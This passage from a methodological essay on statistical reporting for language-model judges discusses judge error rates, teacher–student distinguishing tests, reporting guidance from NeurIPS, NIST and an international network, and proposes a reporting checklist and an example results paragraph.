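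If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, false positives among unchanged answers cancel, and a true drift of zero gives an observed drift of zero on average. But Fiedler shows that the observed drift is then J times the true drift, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a J of 0.85, a true drift of 10 points is observed as 8.5 on average, and a bound of 2.9 points on the observed drift becomes 3.4 points on the true drift. Kaplan's separate classifier for medical advice labeled only 77 percent of known harmful answers as harmful and made no false alarms on correct ones. If those rates also hold for the fine-tuned models, Qwen's measured rate of 54 percent harmful advice after fully harmful training corresponds to a true rate of about 70 percent.

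A bigger problem is the assumption that the judge's error rates stay the same across models. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the text as well as the judge, and Fiedler's biology result shows that one judge with fixed instructions can make very different errors on two models. A null comparison cannot detect this, because both samples come from the same model and so have the same error rates. In the earlier example, the polite and blunt models would each pass a null comparison, but the false gap of 0.072 between them would remain.

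A judge can estimate the difference between two models accurately even if its errors are not stable. On law questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, estimated that Gemma and Qwen were right 72.3 and 69.8 percent of the time. The true figures were 33.4 and 30.8 percent. The estimated gap was therefore 2.5 percentage points, close to the true gap of 2.6. But J was only about 0.16, so with stable errors the judge should have reported a gap of about 0.4 points. Fiedler attributes the match to luck.

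Kaplan's main findings are safer than this comparison may suggest. He compares fine-tuned versions of one model, which probably write more alike than Gemma and Qwen do, and his largest effects are far too big to come from a modest change in error rates. If behavior had not changed, the classifier would have had to mislabel about 30 more answers in every 100 to produce the 30-point drift. In a check of 60 replies, it agreed with the reviewers on 96 percent of those that took a clear position. The drift also grew with the dose, and it appeared again when a different judge graded answers on a seven-point scale.

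The evidence for small drifts is weaker. The classifier had to label every reply, including those that misunderstood the question. When Kaplan excluded the replies that took no position, the 30-point drift shrank only to 27.5 points, but three smaller results were no longer significant. One of these, an apparent 5-point improvement after fine-tuning on correct advice, fell to 2.5 points.

Sixty labelled answers from many configurations are too few to show whether the judge's errors changed when the model was fine-tuned. Testing this requires people to label answers from both versions of the model without knowing which version wrote them, so that the evaluator can calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each. Estimating a false positive rate near 5 percent to within 3 points takes about 200 harmless answers per version. If the behaviour is rare, a random sample will contain too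 few harmful answers to estimate sensitivity. People then also have to label extra answers that the judge flagged and a sample of unflagged ones, and the evaluator has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

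## What a report of a distinguishing advantage should contain

Hasan's paper gives the pairwise judge's accuracy and the filter's coverage but not the number of pairs, so readers have to guess the sample size to compute an interval for 0.081. No reporting standard seems to exist specifically for distinguishing advantages, but several general standards call for error bars, and following any of them would probably have revealed the number of pairs.

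### What existing guidance asks for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should also explain what the error bars measure, which sources of variation they include and how they were calculated. Hasan's classifier results would not meet these requirements because the paper does not define its ± values, and the pairwise results have no error bars. The checklist covers machine learning experiments in general, so it has no specific advice on judges, scores near chance or filtered pairs.

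Miller recommends that evaluators of language models report a standard error with every score, cluster it when questions are related, compare two models question by question, and check in advance that the test is large enough. All of this also applies to a judge's accuracy. But Miller's formulas start from a fixed set of scores, so they don't cover filtered verdicts or absolute values.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's contents as preliminary and voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's practices on uncertainty, data sharing and qualified claims. According to the comment, the draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate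 statistics and item-level results" and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. A paired comparison of Hasan's two students would require item-level results. However, the draft focuses on what models can do, and neither the announcement nor the comment mentions near-chance or filtered scores.

A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistical analysis itself. Its announcement, NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), recommends "explicitly adopting a model for analyzing evaluation results and disclosing related assumptions". It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second, so a report of a distinguishing advantage should also state which prompts its interval applies to.

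AI 800-3 uses mixed models to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one example, a group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two tasks but answered the same question more consistently on the first task. Applying this analysis to a judge's repeated verdicts could help show whether an advantage comes from a few revealing prompts. The announcement applies the method only to ordinary benchmarks and does not discuss filtering.

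The most relevant guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom and the United States. It states that "Results should be reported with appropriate uncertainty quantification". It also tells evaluators to keep the judge's logs and to document how they combine several results on one item. The instruction on combining results nearly covers the swap-consistency filter.

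Some of the network's advice needs adapting for a distinguishing test:

- **Human validation.** The network wants evaluators to check a language model judge against human judgments. A judge of authorship needs no such check, because the evaluator already knows which model wrote each response. The advice does apply when the judge labels behavior.
- **Difficulty.** The network warns that benchmarks that are too hard are not useful for comparing models. In a distinguishing test, a score near chance may be the result that the developer hoped for.
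- **Splitting the data.** As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items to tune prompts and settings and reporting results only on the rest. If an evaluator tuned a judge's instructions this way on 1,000 prompts, 200 to 300 would remain for the test. The smallest advantage it could detect with 80 percent power would then be about 0.08 to 0.10. The network notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and for small advantages most of the data should go to the final test.

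The network's document does not cover how to interpret results or how to test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it does not help in deciding what an advantage of 0.081 implies about a student's behavior.

### A reporting list

The following list adds what the general standards leave out. The last column shows how much of it Hasan provides for the pairwise test.

| What to report | Reason | In Hasan's paper? |
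|---|---|---|
| Convention, as a formula | The same verdicts give 0.081 or 0.162. | Yes |
| Judging format | One judge can have different advantages on single responses and on pairs. | Yes |
| Right and wrong verdicts for each source and order | These counts reveal position bias and unequal error rates. | No |
| Coverage of any filter | Readers need it to calculate the whole-sample advantage. | Yes |
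| Unit of sampling and number of units | Prompts from one template may not be independent. | Templates mentioned, numbers missing |
| Signed estimate with an interval | An absolute value without an interval can make guessing look like skill. | Accuracy shows the sign, but there is no interval |
| How the evaluator trained and chose the judge | Choosing the best judge on the test data inflates its score. | Judge named, but not whether Hasan tried others |
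| Number of comparisons | With many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. | Ten categories shown, no correction |
| Equivalence margin, set in advance | Without it, a small study can pass off a nonsignificant result as equivalence. | No |
| Null comparison | A judge that reliably separates two samples from one model has found a flaw in the data collection. | No |
| Verdicts for every item | Other researchers can check the results and run further tests. | Data promised, but the link did not open in October 2026 |

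Not every study needs every item. An author who claims only that two models differ can leave out the margin, for example.

When a pairwise test shows each pair in both orders, four counts per student cover several rows of the table: the number of pairs on which the judge was right twice, was wrong twice, chose the first position twice, and chose the second position twice. From these counts a reader can calculate the number of pairs, the coverage, the filtered and whole-sample advantages, and the position bias.

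The null comparison is most useful if the second sample from the teacher goes through the same steps as the student's answers, with the same length limit, server settings and text cleaning. Otherwise the comparison cannot reveal a difference that those steps introduced.

The judging format also determines the score to expect when there is no advantage to detect, and this score is not always one half. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The usual test is whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. But if the error can take many forms, a model that merely reproduces the training frequencies gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among the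 wrong ones, so the correct solution has the higher probability in every comparison.

Krestnikov instead compared the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together, a measure on which a model that only reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 50 percent. The largest model trained on the main set of problems scored 59.0 percent on this measure and 87.4 percent on the pairwise one, so its excess over 50 percent was about four times as large in the pairwise format. These scores measure a model's preference for correct answers rather than a judge's ability to identify a source, but a distinguishing test also needs a stated format and a known null value.

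### A model results paragraph

The paragraph below reports Hasan's pairwise test using the published figures and the intervals that follow from them. Bold type marks the gaps.

> Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct read each prompt with one answer from the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and one from the student, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and guessed which was the teacher's. It judged each pair in both orders. Advantages are accuracy minus 1/2, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses. Over all pairs and both orders, the advantage fell from 0.102 (0.078 to 0.126) before fine-tuning to 0.043 (0.021 to 0.065) afterwards, a difference of 0.059 (0.026 to 0.092; p = 0.0004). The judge chose the same answer in both orders on 64.4 percent of pairs before fine-tuning and 53.4 percent afterwards. On those pairs, its advantage was 0.158 (0.121 to 0.194) before and 0.081 (0.038 to 0.122) after. On the other pairs, it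 chose the same position twice **(split between first and second position not reported)**. The intervals assume 1,000 pairs **(actual number not reported)** and independent prompts **(number of templates not reported)**. With 500 pairs, they would be about 1.4 times as wide, and the p-value for the fall would be 0.013. The test of the fall treats the results before and after fine-tuning as independent **(verdicts for each prompt not available)**. The study set no equivalence margin, so these results do not support a claim that the student is indistinguishable from its teacher. **The study also does not report a null comparison or whether other judges were tried.** The results apply to this judge and to new prompts from the same templates.

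The paragraph puts the whole-sample advantages first. It leaves out the 49 percent reduction and the ranking of prompt categories because the data are too imprecise to support them. The most important missing detail is the number of pairs, which Hasan could state. Hasan could work out most of the other missing details from the judge's existing verdicts.

### The objection that this costs too much

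A researcher trying out an idea on a few hundred prompts may reasonably object to an eleven-item list. Exploratory studies help decide which questions deserve a larger experiment, and heavy reporting requirements could delay these studies or keep them from being published. The NeurIPS checklist allows authors to omit error bars if they explain why, for instance because calculating them would require too much computation. NAAIMES acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources and does not specify which items they should prioritize.

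Some of these requirements take a lot of computation. Princeton University researchers recommend running every task several times and used five runs per task in their study of AI agents. A null comparison for Hasan's test would require up to 1,000 more teacher answers and 2,000 more judge calls. An exploratory study can skip these steps if it limits its claims accordingly.

Calculating an interval from existing verdicts, however, requires no further model calls, and readers can do it themselves if the verdicts are public. With 1,000 prompts, two students and two orders, Hasan's pairwise test would fit in a table of 4,000 rows. Each row needs only the prompt number, template number, prompt category, student, order of the answers and judge's choice. The file would be smaller than a megabyte, and the evaluation code must already have recorded most of this information to calculate the accuracy.

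Free software can do much of the analysis. The library that Chandrahas describes reads a table with one row per item and returns a difference, an interval and a paired test in one function call. The package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* makes a similar comparison in four lines of Python. Either can compare whole-sample advantages if the researcher enters a score for each prompt and student, but the filtered advantage needs some extra code.

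Without item-level data, readers may be unable to answer a question that the original researchers could have settled. Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 test questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models in the ranking were not significant. Because only the total scores were public, Chandrahas had to treat the results as independent, even though the models had answered the same questions. A paired test might have found some of the three gaps significant, but it requires item-level results.

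Publishing the prompts and responses as well would let readers look for the features that identified the teacher. The Princeton researchers used transcripts from a customer service benchmark in a similar way and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which they could not have learned from the accuracy scores. Sometimes there are good reasons to withhold the text, such as preventing future models from training on the test questions. The report can then publish only the verdicts, with anonymous prompt and template numbers, and readers can still compute the intervals and paired tests.

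Readers cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the researcher tried five other judges first, looked at twenty categories and published ten, or chose the equivalence margin after seeing the result. Only the researcher knows these things, and can report each in a sentence. A reasonable minimum for exploratory work is therefore the table of verdicts, a description of how the researcher chose the judge and the comparisons, and any margin set in advance.
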